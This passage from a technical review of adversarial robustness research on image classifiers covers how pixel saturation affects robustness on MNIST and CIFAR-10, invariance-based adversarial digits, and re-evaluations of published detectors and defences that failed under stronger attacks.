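| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (level 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

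Smoothing cost the MNIST networks up to 12 points of robust accuracy and almost no clean accuracy under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, saturation at level 16 raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. (Those are the figures in the paper's main text. Its appendix, which the table follows, has 79.4% and 79.9% for level 16.)

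The group also counted how often the attack failed to change a network's answer, right or wrong. The share was 43.6% on the original photographs and 98.4% at level 16, so nearly all the remaining errors at level 16 were on images that the network misclassified without any attack.

Some of these scores are probably too high, because the attacks used only 10 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. For rounded MNIST, though, Ding and colleagues also trained a network with a method that certifies its predictions. Its provable robust error was 3.00% at a clean accuracy of 97.65%, compared with a provable robust error of 37.70% for the same method on the original digits. Part of this difference may arise only because proofs are easier when the pixels are black and white.

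### What saturation does to the attacker

Most of the CIFAR-10 result follows from the saturation formula. Pixel values come in steps of 1/255, so none is exactly 0.5. The closest value above it is 128/255, or 0.502, which saturation at level 16 raises to 0.75. An attacker who may change this by 8/255 can lower it only to 0.72, which still rounds to 1. A classifier that first rounds the saturated image would therefore get the same black-and-white picture with or without the attack. An ordinary network classifies 80.3% of such pictures correctly, so a robust accuracy of 80.3% is achievable at level 16, and also at level 8, where 128/255 becomes 0.625. The adversarially trained networks came close to this figure at both levels.

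Saturation also gives the attacker more control over shading. Level 16 compresses original shades between 0.6 and 1 into the range from 0.91 to 1. Lowering a white pixel by the limit of 8/255 in the saturated image therefore has the same effect as darkening it from 1 to 0.80 in the original, a change more than six times the limit. An ordinary network can still use the compressed shades, which explains how it keeps a clean accuracy of 92.9%. A robust network can make little use of them, which is probably why its clean accuracy drops to about 80%, the level an ordinary network reaches on purely black-and-white pictures.

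Altering the pixel values leaves the task the same for a person and nearly the same for an ordinary network, but a robust network loses some of the information it had. The change also prevents the attacker from turning dark pixels into light ones.

### Exposure, clothing and edges

Changes in exposure are more realistic than saturation at level 16, because exposure varies between cameras. Ding and colleagues imitated these changes with gamma correction, which replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. They used values of γ from 0.6, which brightens a mid-grey of 0.5 to 0.66, to 1.4, which darkens it to 0.38. Clean accuracy hardly changed with γ after ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely after adversarial training. The same training method could therefore reach quite different robust accuracies on two sets of photographs of the same objects, only because one set is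 darker. Since the group retrained the network for every γ, the result applies to comparisons between datasets, not to how a trained network would cope with a change of light.

They also compared Fashion-MNIST with a version they had passed through the Canny edge detector, a standard program that reduces a picture to its outlines in pure black and white.

| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
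|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less detail than the original Fashion-MNIST images, so models with ordinary training classify them less accurately, but robust accuracy is 21 points higher on the outlines. On Fashion-MNIST, as on CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly reduces clean accuracy, and attacks cause a further large loss, whereas results on the outlines resemble those on rounded MNIST.

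Ding and colleagues conclude that people who want a more demanding test than MNIST should consider what makes a dataset harder. More complicated shapes make classification harder, but robustness is still easy to achieve as long as every pixel is black or white. For a small dataset meant to stand in for photographs, including shades of grey matters more than including classes that are hard to tell apart, such as coats and shirts.

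### Why an invertible change can alter robust error

Robust accuracy can change while clean accuracy stays the same because an invertible transformation of the images does not change the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve. If a map T never sends two images to the same result, it can be undone. A classifier that first undoes T and then applies the original best rule gives the same answers as before. Saturation at any finite level is such a map.

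This argument fails under attack, because the attacker changes the transformed image, and undoing T may enlarge the change. For example, reducing the contrast of every image tenfold puts all values between 0.45 and 0.55. This loses no information, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.05 can now turn any image a uniform grey.

Ding and colleagues give an example in which even the range of pixel values stays the same. Images with d pixels are spread evenly over the cube of all possible images, and each class occupies half of the cube. If the class depends only on whether the first pixel is above 1/2, the attacker succeeds only when that pixel is within ε of 1/2. This is true of a fraction 2ε of the images, or about 6% when ε is 8/255.

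In the second problem, the class depends on whether the sum of all d pixel values is above d/2. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the same direction moves the sum by εd, which is 96 for an image of CIFAR-10's size, with 3,072 values. The standard deviation of the sum is √(d/12), or 16, so the attacker can push almost every image across the cut. The paper proves a looser bound that holds for any d. It shows that the robust error is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²), which is 92% here and approaches 100% as images get larger. Both problems have a Bayes error of zero, and an invertible map turns the half-cube of one problem into that of the other.

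The example shows that robust error can change under an invertible map, but it is little evidence of how much a mild change to real images will matter. A map between the two half-cubes may scramble a picture beyond recognition, and evenly spread images look like television static. The group also proves that on such data, with ten equally common classes, any classifier with perfect clean accuracy fails on at least 94% of images when the attacker is allowed an L2 change of 0.5, equivalent to moving one pixel halfway from black to white. Real digits are evidently very different, given the network with a provable error of 3% on rounded MNIST. For real images, the retraining experiments are much better evidence than the theorems.

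### Does the attacker simply have less room?

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker can make a grey pixel lighter or darker but can only make a black pixel lighter. Saturation therefore shrinks the set of images that the attacker may choose from. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, rounding reduces the volume of the permitted region by a factor of about 2 to the power 2,988 on average.

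Ding and colleagues tested this explanation by letting PGD leave the range from 0 to 1, which makes the volume the same for every image. Robust accuracy fell from 79.7% to 79.4% on rounded CIFAR-10 and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original photographs. The largest drop was on rounded MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%. Volume evidently explains very little of the 36-point difference between the two versions of CIFAR-10. This makes sense if robustness depends on keeping dark and light apart, since lowering a black pixel below 0 does not bring it closer to white.

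### Does the distance between classes explain it?

Saturation also moves images further apart, so an attacker should need a larger change to cross the gap between classes. To measure this gap, Ding and colleagues took each image's average L2 distance to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes, then averaged the smallest tenth of these distances within each class. They chose L2 because the L∞ distance between two images is nearly always close to 1. Across their altered datasets, the distance between classes rose and fell with robust accuracy.

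They then looked for datasets with equal distances but different robustness. They matched the distances in three smoothed versions of MNIST by reducing the contrast of the original and the rounded digits, multiplying each pixel's distance from 0.5 by a constant. The table gives the robust accuracies.

| Distance between classes | Smoothed digits | Original digits, less contrast | Rounded digits, less contrast |
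|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

In the bottom row, robust accuracy differs by nine points between datasets with the same distance. An L2 distance adds up differences over the whole image and does not show whether individual pixels lie near a cut-off. The rounded digits in that row have a contrast factor of 0.79, so their pixels are either 0.105 or 0.895. An attacker with a limit of 0.3 can move these to 0.405 and 0.595, which a cut-off at 0.5 still separates. By the same arithmetic, robustness would have to collapse at a factor of 0.6, where both values can reach 0.5. Robustness must therefore fall eventually as the distance shrinks, but it need not fall steadily.

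Another way to measure distance is to find the two closest images that belong to different classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) did this with the L∞ norm in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.737 on MNIST, 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images, 0.094 on SVHN. An attacker can make two images coincide only if they are no further apart than twice the attack limit, which is 0.6 for the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 and 0.063 for a limit of 8/255. The smallest distance is larger than this in all three datasets, so some classifier could label every one of these images correctly under attack.

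Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods are at fault, in particular because the robustness they produce carries over poorly from training images to test images. They show that a robust classifier exists, but not that it can be learned from the available images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes one obstacle to learning it. Even when the classes are well separated, an image can be closer to an example of another class than to any example of its own, in which case labelling it by its nearest known neighbour gives the wrong answer.

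### Information that is too faint to rely on

Like Schmidt and colleagues, Ding and colleagues found a wide gap between robust accuracy on the training images (90.3%) and the test images (43.2%) when they used the original CIFAR-10 photographs. On rounded photographs, the scores were 99.9% and 79.7%. This 20-point gap is no larger than the gap in clean accuracy after ordinary training on the same rounded photographs, so rounding removed nearly all the difficulty that the attack had added.

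Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 versions kept rising as training images were added, up to the full 50,000, but on the MNIST versions it levelled off at 27,000 of the 60,000. Making the network four times as wide raised robust accuracy on the most heavily smoothed digits only from 83.1% to 83.8%.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, describe an artificial problem in which ordinary learning is easy but robust learning is practically impossible. Each example has many large features, all either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a class to every combination of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature also indicates that class. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature and always be right. An attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule, and knowing the class of one combination doesn't help predict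 the others. With 22 large features there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 60,000 examples covers at most 1.4% of them, and any classifier can only guess at the rest. Averaged over all such rules, its robust accuracy is below 51%.

Photographs are a less extreme case, but they also contain faint information that ordinary networks can use. Prach and Lampert kept only the directions in the data along which images vary very little, and networks could still classify the images well. Changes within the attacker's limit can mask these small differences, so a robust network has to learn from larger ones, which takes more examples. The shades that saturation compresses are the same kind of faint information. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, which measured certified accuracy under an L2 limit, more training images reliably improved robustness on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

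The saturation result has some independent confirmation. *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020) reports a small test of several kinds of model on two CIFAR-10 classes. All of them, including a support vector machine, which is much simpler than a deep network, were more robust on rounded images but had slightly lower clean accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still lists the sensitivity to pixel values as a critical finding.

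Pixel values explain only part of the difference in robustness. When both datasets are rounded to zeros and ones, robust accuracy is about 80% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on MNIST, because objects are harder to recognise than digits in black and white. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, used blends of digits and photographs and likewise found that the task matters as well as the images. Image size seems to matter less. Xiong and colleagues report that Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to the size of CIFAR-10 images and found that classifiers trained on them were still more robust than CIFAR-10 classifiers.

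## What a perturbation limit means on a digit: other norms, and changes that alter the number

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained gets 88% of the test images right when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.3. In 2018, Schott and colleagues searched for the smallest number of pixels an attacker must change, by any amount, to fool it, and found that four were enough for half of the images. An undefended network in the same test was harder to fool, with a median of nine pixels.

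The network's learned thresholds remove faint changes but not a full switch from black to white. This largely explains why its robustness depends on the kind of change and not only on its L2 length. The network mostly withstands a change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels, which has an L2 length of 8.4, whereas switching four pixels gives a length of at most 2.

### Attacks that change few pixels by a lot

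Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, had already dropped the L∞ limit. They used the elastic-net attack, which looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here f falls as a wrong digit's score rises relative to the others, and stops falling once that digit leads by a margin κ. The L1 term favours changes confined to a few pixels. With β = 0 the formula gives the Carlini–Wagner attack. Sharma and Chen crafted their images by attacking three undefended networks of the same design together, then tested those images on the defended network.

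On 1,000 test images with κ = 30, the elastic-net attack fooled the defended network 94.5% of the time. The average change was 34 in L1 and 4.2 in L2, and the most-altered pixel changed by 0.97. PGD matched this success rate only with a limit far above 0.3. At 0.8 it fooled the network on 99.9% of the images, but the average L1 change was 270, which covered the picture in visible noise. The L1 term mattered most when the changes were small. At κ = 10, the elastic-net attack succeeded on 39.9% of images and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 4.9%.

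Sharma and Chen judged by eye that their altered digits were still legible, but this judgement needs some caution. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) lists the distances between 10,000 MNIST images, and the closest pair of different digits is only 19.2 apart in L1 and 3.0 in L2. An average L1 change of 34 is therefore large enough to turn some digits into others.

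Schott and colleagues used smaller changes, so their evidence is firmer. At an L2 limit of 1.5, the adversarially trained network classified 35% of images correctly, compared with 8% for the ordinary network, a far smaller gain than in L∞. Mądry and colleagues' plots had suggested that the median L2 distance to a misclassified image was above 5. Schott and colleagues got 1.4, mainly because they used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's final classifications, not its gradients. An iterated gradient attack at the 1.5 limit left the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 88%, so gradient masking had hidden most of the weakness.

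*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same result for another MNIST network trained only against L∞ changes, whose accuracy fell to 18.2% under the Boundary Attack and 5.3% under an L1 attack. A network trained against L∞, L2 and L1 changes together kept 72.4% and 70.7% accuracy under the same two attacks, and 98.3% on clean images. Training an MNIST network against one kind of change therefore does not protect it against the others, but it can be trained to withstand several kinds.

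### Classifying a digit by redrawing it

Schott and colleagues wanted a classifier that goes wrong only on images that would also puzzle a person. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), redraws the image as a 0, as a 1 and so on, and picks the digit whose drawing fits best. It works as follows:

1. For each digit, train a separate variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a short code z while the other, the generator G, turns a code back into an image. The generator for 3s learns from 3s alone.
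2. To classify a new image x, set the compressing networks aside, since an attacker could fool them like any other network. For each digit, try 8,000 random codes, take the best and improve it with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Give each digit c the score

ℓ(c) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / 2σ² − D(z) ]

where σ is a constant and D(z) is a penalty for codes that would be unusual for a real digit.

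4. Choose the digit with the highest score. To turn scores into probabilities, ABS adds a small constant to every digit's weight, so an image that resembles no digit gets roughly equal probabilities for all ten.

Small L2 changes do little harm because they can only slightly alter the image's distance from each drawing. If we ignore the penalty, let the best drawing of the right digit be at distance a from the image and the best drawing of any other digit at distance b. A change of length ε can raise the first distance to at most a + ε and lower the second to no less than b − ε, so the answer can't change while ε is below (b − a)/2. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed distance of 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method. Their guarantee depends on the search in step 2 finding the best drawing, which they consider very nearly true but did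 not prove.

They also tested Binary ABS, which first rounds every pixel of the test image to 0 or 1. The table gives robust accuracies under all their attacks combined, and its second column gives the median number of changed pixels.

| Classifier | Median pixels changed | L0 limit 12 | L2 limit 1.5 | L∞ limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9 | 19% | 8% | 0% |
| Ordinary network, rounded input | 11 | 38% | 3% | 64% |
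| Nearest neighbour | 10 | 34% | 53% | 22% |
| Adversarially trained network | 4 | 0% | 35% | 88% |
| ABS | 22 | 78% | 80% | 8% |
| Binary ABS | 36 | 82% | 39% | 77% |

No classifier does well in all three columns. ABS fails under the L∞ limit, which permits L2 changes of up to 8.4. Rounding each pixel to black or white fixes this failure but halves the L2 score, probably because an attacker then needs only half as large a change to switch a pixel. Lowering a white pixel from 1 to just under 0.5 is enough, since rounding then turns it fully black.

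The search in step 2 also hinders ordinary gradient attacks, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given ABS an unfair advantage. They therefore estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need no gradients, and designed an attack specifically for ABS. This attack repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards the best drawing of the most likely wrong digit until the answer changes. On its own, it left ABS with 85% accuracy at the L2 limit.

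It is still unclear whether a stronger attack would lower these scores. The 2019 paper on several norms copied them and treated them as upper estimates. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) also copied the L∞ figures. For L0 it lists 43% for ABS and 63% for Binary ABS, but these figures reflect a looser limit of 25 changed pixels instead of 12, not a better attack.

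ABS performed poorly on photographs in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, classifying only 54% of unmodified images correctly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that Binary ABS works only on greyscale images, so it cannot replace ABS on CIFAR-10's colour images.

On MNIST, the smallest changes that fooled ABS often produced a shape halfway between two digits, as its designers had hoped. The changes that fooled the adversarially trained network were plainly visible but made little sense to a person. A digit halfway between an 8 and a 3 is a problem for the test, because the original label may no longer be right.

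### Turning an 8 into a 3

Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches the label of the original image. This assumes that no change within the limit alters the digit. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for changes within the limit that do alter it. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the reverse of the ordinary kind, people see a new digit but the model keeps the old label.

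A network that rounds each input pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 is easy to fool. If an attacker adds the missing strokes of a 4 to an image of a 1, in a grey just below 0.5, a person reads a 4, but rounding erases the new strokes and the network receives the original 1.

For other classifiers, the group wrote a program that needs no access to any model. One of their examples starts with a test image of an 8:

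1. The program goes through training images of the other nine digits. It may rotate each by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, slant it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%, none of which should change what the digit is.
2. It picks the transformed image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, in this case a 3.
3. It marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5 and sorts them into clusters. Here there are three clusters, and only one of them matters for telling an 8 from a 3.
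4. It applies every combination of clusters to the 8, which gives eight candidates. A separate generative network then rates how much each looks like a real digit, so that the program can leave out unnecessary changes. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average.

The successful changes covered 26 pixels on average. The procedure is simpler for L∞ limits. The program chooses a digit that resembles the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, aligns it with the original, and moves every pixel of the original towards it as far as the limit allows.

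### What people saw and what the models answered

Jacobsen and colleagues altered 100 MNIST test images in this way and showed them to 40 people, mixed with unmodified digits. For 98 out of 100 unmodified images, all the evaluators who saw the image agreed on its label. Changing a few pixels altered the perceived digit in 55% of cases according to the paper's table and 48% according to its text. The lower figure is the share of images on which at least 70% of evaluators agreed on one new digit. The higher figure is probably the share for which the most common answer was a new digit. L∞ changes of 0.3 altered the perceived digit less often, in 21% and 14% of cases respectively.

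The group then measured how often various models agreed with people on the images whose digit had changed. For the few-pixel changes, an undefended baseline agreed in 54% of cases. A classifier that Bafna and colleagues had designed to withstand such changes agreed in only 38%, a difference of about nine images out of roughly 55. Two other robust models did slightly better than the baseline. ABS agreed in 58% of cases and Mądry and colleagues' network in 56%, although the few-pixel changes exceeded that network's L∞ limit. These results alone do not show that robust models in general agree with people less often than undefended ones.

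The 2020 study, by the same five researchers, makes a stronger case. It adds an L∞ limit of 0.4, images that one of the researchers altered by hand, and a different undefended network, a ResNet-18. The table shows how often each model agreed with people on the automatically altered images that had become a different digit.

| Model | Few pixels changed | L∞ 0.3 | L∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
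| Bafna and colleagues' classifier | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Trained against L∞ changes | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against L2 changes | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The undefended network now has the highest score in every column. In the first column, the robust models have the same scores as in 2019 and only the baseline has changed, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the choice of undefended network. The L∞ columns are based on only 21 and 37 images, but the two models most robust to L∞ changes in the ordinary sense have the lowest scores in both.

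Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with certified robustness. Huan Zhang's group had proved in 2019 that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, the network keeps the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). People had kept the original label on 63 of the 100 images, so the network was probably wrong on nearly all the rest. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, and many of these images had changed enough to need a different one.

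Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated part of the test with a network of Mądry and colleagues' design. They used 100 images that the 2020 group had altered by hand. Their network agreed with people on 80.0% of these images before adversarial training and 57.9% afterwards. Both figures come from the same design, so this comparison avoids the doubt about the baseline.

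### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of limit prevents both kinds of error. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different digit. If a model keeps its correct answer for x under every change up to an ε larger than ε*(x), it must misclassify the image that now shows a different digit. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the model may still misclassify x after larger changes that leave the digit intact, such as a slight shift of the whole image.

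The argument requires that the norm not match human perception, meaning that some altered images that still show the same digit are further from the original than some that show a different one. This is true of L0, L2 and L∞. The paper also proves that finding a distance without this flaw is as hard as classifying perfectly, because a classifier with such a distance could simply give each image the label of its nearest labelled example.

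The two halves of the argument are not equally strong. A model that is robust within a limit above ε*(x) must make an error, but if the limit is below ε*(x), the model may make mistakes on larger changes and doesn't have to. The argument shows only that robustness within a fixed limit isn't enough to make a classifier perfect.

Tramèr and colleagues give two conditions under which a model can learn to ignore changes that turn an 8 into a 3 and still score 99% on ordinary digits. First, the training set must not contain images of different digits that lie within the perturbation limit of each other. MNIST meets this condition because its digits are centred and tidy, and the in-between shapes are missing. Second, the data must contain a feature that predicts the label and survives large changes but doesn't define the digit. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This has little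 to do with being an 8 in general, but it is a fairly good clue in MNIST, and a change of 0.4 per pixel barely affects it.

They make the second condition precise with an artificial problem. One feature, equal to +½ or −½, determines the true class. Another, equal to +1 or −1, has no real connection to the class but nearly always agrees with it in the cleaned-up data. A model that uses only the second feature withstands every change of up to 0.99 and scores almost perfectly. An attacker who moves the first feature by a little more than ½ changes the true class, and the model is then wrong almost every time.

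If this explanation is right, more varied training data should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who could also rotate and shift the digits. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended network.

As a more direct remedy, Rauter and colleagues had ten people label 500 automatically altered digits and added these to the PGD examples during training. The resulting network classified 79% of PGD examples correctly at a limit of 0.3 and agreed with people on 71% of the hand-altered digits. PGD training alone gave 88.9% and 57.9%. Training on the two kinds of example in sequence worked less well. The human labels were essential because many of the program's changes had failed to alter the digit. When the group retrained an undefended network using the program's own labels, its clean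 accuracy fell to 7.9%. Each robustness score comes from 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

### How large a limit can MNIST bear?

One could reply that the problem is the limit rather than robust training, since nobody should train or test a model at 0.4 if a change of that size can turn an 8 into a 3. Jacobsen and colleagues partly agree, and advise researchers to set their limits carefully.

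Yang and colleagues found that images of different digits lie far apart in L∞. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) calculates the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a set of MNIST images under attack, and gets zero for nearly every limit below 0.5. A classifier could therefore keep its answers fixed on these images at a limit of 0.3 or 0.4. But these calculations keep the original labels and consider only images in the dataset, so they do not show that a classifier should give the same answer after a change that large.

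Training also does not reliably fail when the limit is too large. Training at 0.4 failed for Sharma and Chen, but Tramèr and colleagues, who used a weaker attack for the first pass through the data, reached 90% robust accuracy at that limit.

The images altered by hand are the best guide to whether a perturbation limit preserves the digit. At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a new digit for 88% of these images. At 0.3, the share was 26%. The usual scoring still treats the original digit as correct, so a classifier that always agreed with people would be marked wrong on the images whose digit had changed. Its robust accuracy could be no higher than about 12% at 0.4 and 74% at 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 88% at 0.3, above the maximum for such a classifier. The 74% estimate is rough because the hand-altered set had only 50 images, but a more skilful editor could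 only lower it.

Tramèr and colleagues object that a smaller limit does not solve the problem. They trained networks at limits from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with human labels fell as the limit rose. Even networks trained at limits below 0.1 agreed less than an undefended one. Robustness to ordinary attacks stops near the training limit. For example, a network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3. Its unwanted insensitivity to changes in the digit extends further, since it made more errors than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

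This is a real drawback of adversarial training, but it involves changes larger than the limit in question. It doesn't show that a test at 0.1 counts wrong answers as correct, as a test at 0.4 clearly does. The evidence rules out 0.4 and makes 0.3 hard to defend as a limit that leaves digits intact. The 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used is much safer, though none of these studies measured human judgments of changes of 0.1 or 0.2. A single limit for all digits may also be too crude, because Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others.

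The limits Schott and colleagues used for the other norms look more reasonable. Their limit of twelve pixels is less than half the average number of pixels the program needed to change a digit. An L2 change of 1.5 is just under half the distance between the closest pair of different digits, so it is nearly too large for a few images and probably harmless for most.

### The missing test on SVHN

Nobody appears to have run the same test on SVHN. The program that turned an 8 into a 3 would not work well there because it compares images pixel by pixel, and images of two house numbers differ mostly in wall colour and lighting. Tramèr and colleagues also chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models withstood large changes.

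Even the much smaller limit usually used on SVHN, 8/255, can let an attacker erase a faint digit. If the digit's brightness differs from that of the wall behind it by no more than 16/255, the attacker can lighten one and darken the other by up to 8/255 until they match. Counting the SVHN test images with so little contrast would be an easy first check, and it would not need human evaluators.

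## Defences that held on digits and failed on larger images or under stronger attacks

A defence can score well on MNIST and still be of little use, for either of two reasons. Digits may be so easy to defend that a real gain on them does not carry over to photographs, or the attack may have been too weak to find the adversarial examples that existed, so that the gain was never real. A tester can distinguish the two by running a stronger attack on the same network and digits, within the same perturbation limit. If robust accuracy collapses, the original attack was too weak. If it holds, and the same method fails on photographs under an equally strong attack, then digits were easier to defend than photographs.

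Between 2017 and 2020, a few research groups attacked more than thirty published defences again. They rarely tested the same defence on both digits and photographs, so the cause of a failure is clearer in some cases than in others.

### Ten detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10

A detector is meant to recognise altered images and reject them, rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used their own attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong answer. They first ran it as if the detector did not exist, then adapted it to fool the classifier and the detector together. On MNIST, the attack needed an average change of 2.05 to fool an undefended network, a figure that a useful detector should raise considerably.

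| Detector | Average L2 change needed on MNIST (2.05 without a detector) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 2.26 | less than 5% above the undefended figure |
| Separate detecting network | 2.31 | less than 5% above the undefended figure |
| Kernel density estimation | 3.81 | no protection |
| Random dropout | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times the undefended figure |

Kernel density estimation, a proposal by Feinman and colleagues, worked best on MNIST. It compares an image x with the training images of the class t that the network assigns to it:

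K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over all images s in Xₜ

Here Xₜ is the set of training images of class t, h(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and σ is a constant. If the image's features are far from those of every training image in the class, the score is close to zero and the detector rejects the image. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector by making an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusting it with a penalty for a low score. On MNIST, this made the average change to the image 86% larger. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against the ordinary attack. In 80% of cases the adversarial example scored higher than the original photograph, so a detector that rejected the altered image would have rejected the original too.

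The gain on MNIST looks real because it held up against an attack designed for this detector. A change of 3.81 is large enough to turn some digits into others, and Carlini and Wagner say that people begin to notice changes of this size. They believe the detector works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and earlier work had found a very similar method effective on MNIST. The digits were easy to defend in this case, although a better attack might still lower the 3.81.

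Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked because of a quirk of MNIST. It used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. Adversarial digits contained unusual amounts of the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always pure black in MNIST because the digits are centred. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mostly of border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A typical attack brightens these pixels slightly, which makes the attack detectable. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the last patterns. On CIFAR-10, adversarial and ordinary images showed no such difference.

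The first two detectors in the table did well on MNIST because the attack was weak and the dataset was easy. Grosse and colleagues retrained the network with an eleventh class for adversarial examples, and Gong and colleagues trained a second network to recognise them. On MNIST, these detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of adversarial examples from an attacker who ignored them. An attacker who took them into account always succeeded, with changes only 10% to 13% larger than usual. On CIFAR-10, the detectors did badly even against the attacker who ignored them. To catch 70% of the adversarial examples, they had to reject 40% of the unmodified photographs.

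Random dropout, another detector by Feinman and colleagues, switches off random parts of the network several times and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. It is an exception to the general pattern because it helped more, in relative terms, on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The change needed for a successful attack grew fivefold on CIFAR-10 and by 80% on MNIST. A change of 1.1, the CIFAR-10 figure, is still invisible on a photograph. Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the examples, but they succeeded 98% of the time after changing the attack's loss function.

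A misleading baseline can also make a defence look good on digits. Bhagoji and colleagues fed a simple fully connected network only the first few principal components of each digit. With 25 components, an attacker had to change the image nearly three times as much as with all 784. But an undefended convolutional network was more accurate and harder to fool.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that testing a defence on MNIST alone is not enough. On CIFAR-10, some of the defences that their designers had tested only on MNIST kept the classifier from being accurate, some could not detect even FGSM, and the rest were weaker than other defences. Carlini and Wagner considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test in 2017, but thought ImageNet might become necessary.

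### Gradient masking as a source of false scores

A year later, both researchers took part in a similar study of defences that try to classify altered images correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their designers had claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, and the three researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

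When a defence claimed robustness on MNIST and another dataset, Athalye and colleagues tested it only on the larger one, so they tested six of the nine defences on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on MNIST. This rule saves work, since one successful attack is enough to refute a general claim. But it leaves the MNIST claims of the other defences untested, and a defence that fails on CIFAR-10 may still work on digits. Athalye and colleagues also warn that defences are hard to compare across datasets, because ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and MNIST a much easier one.

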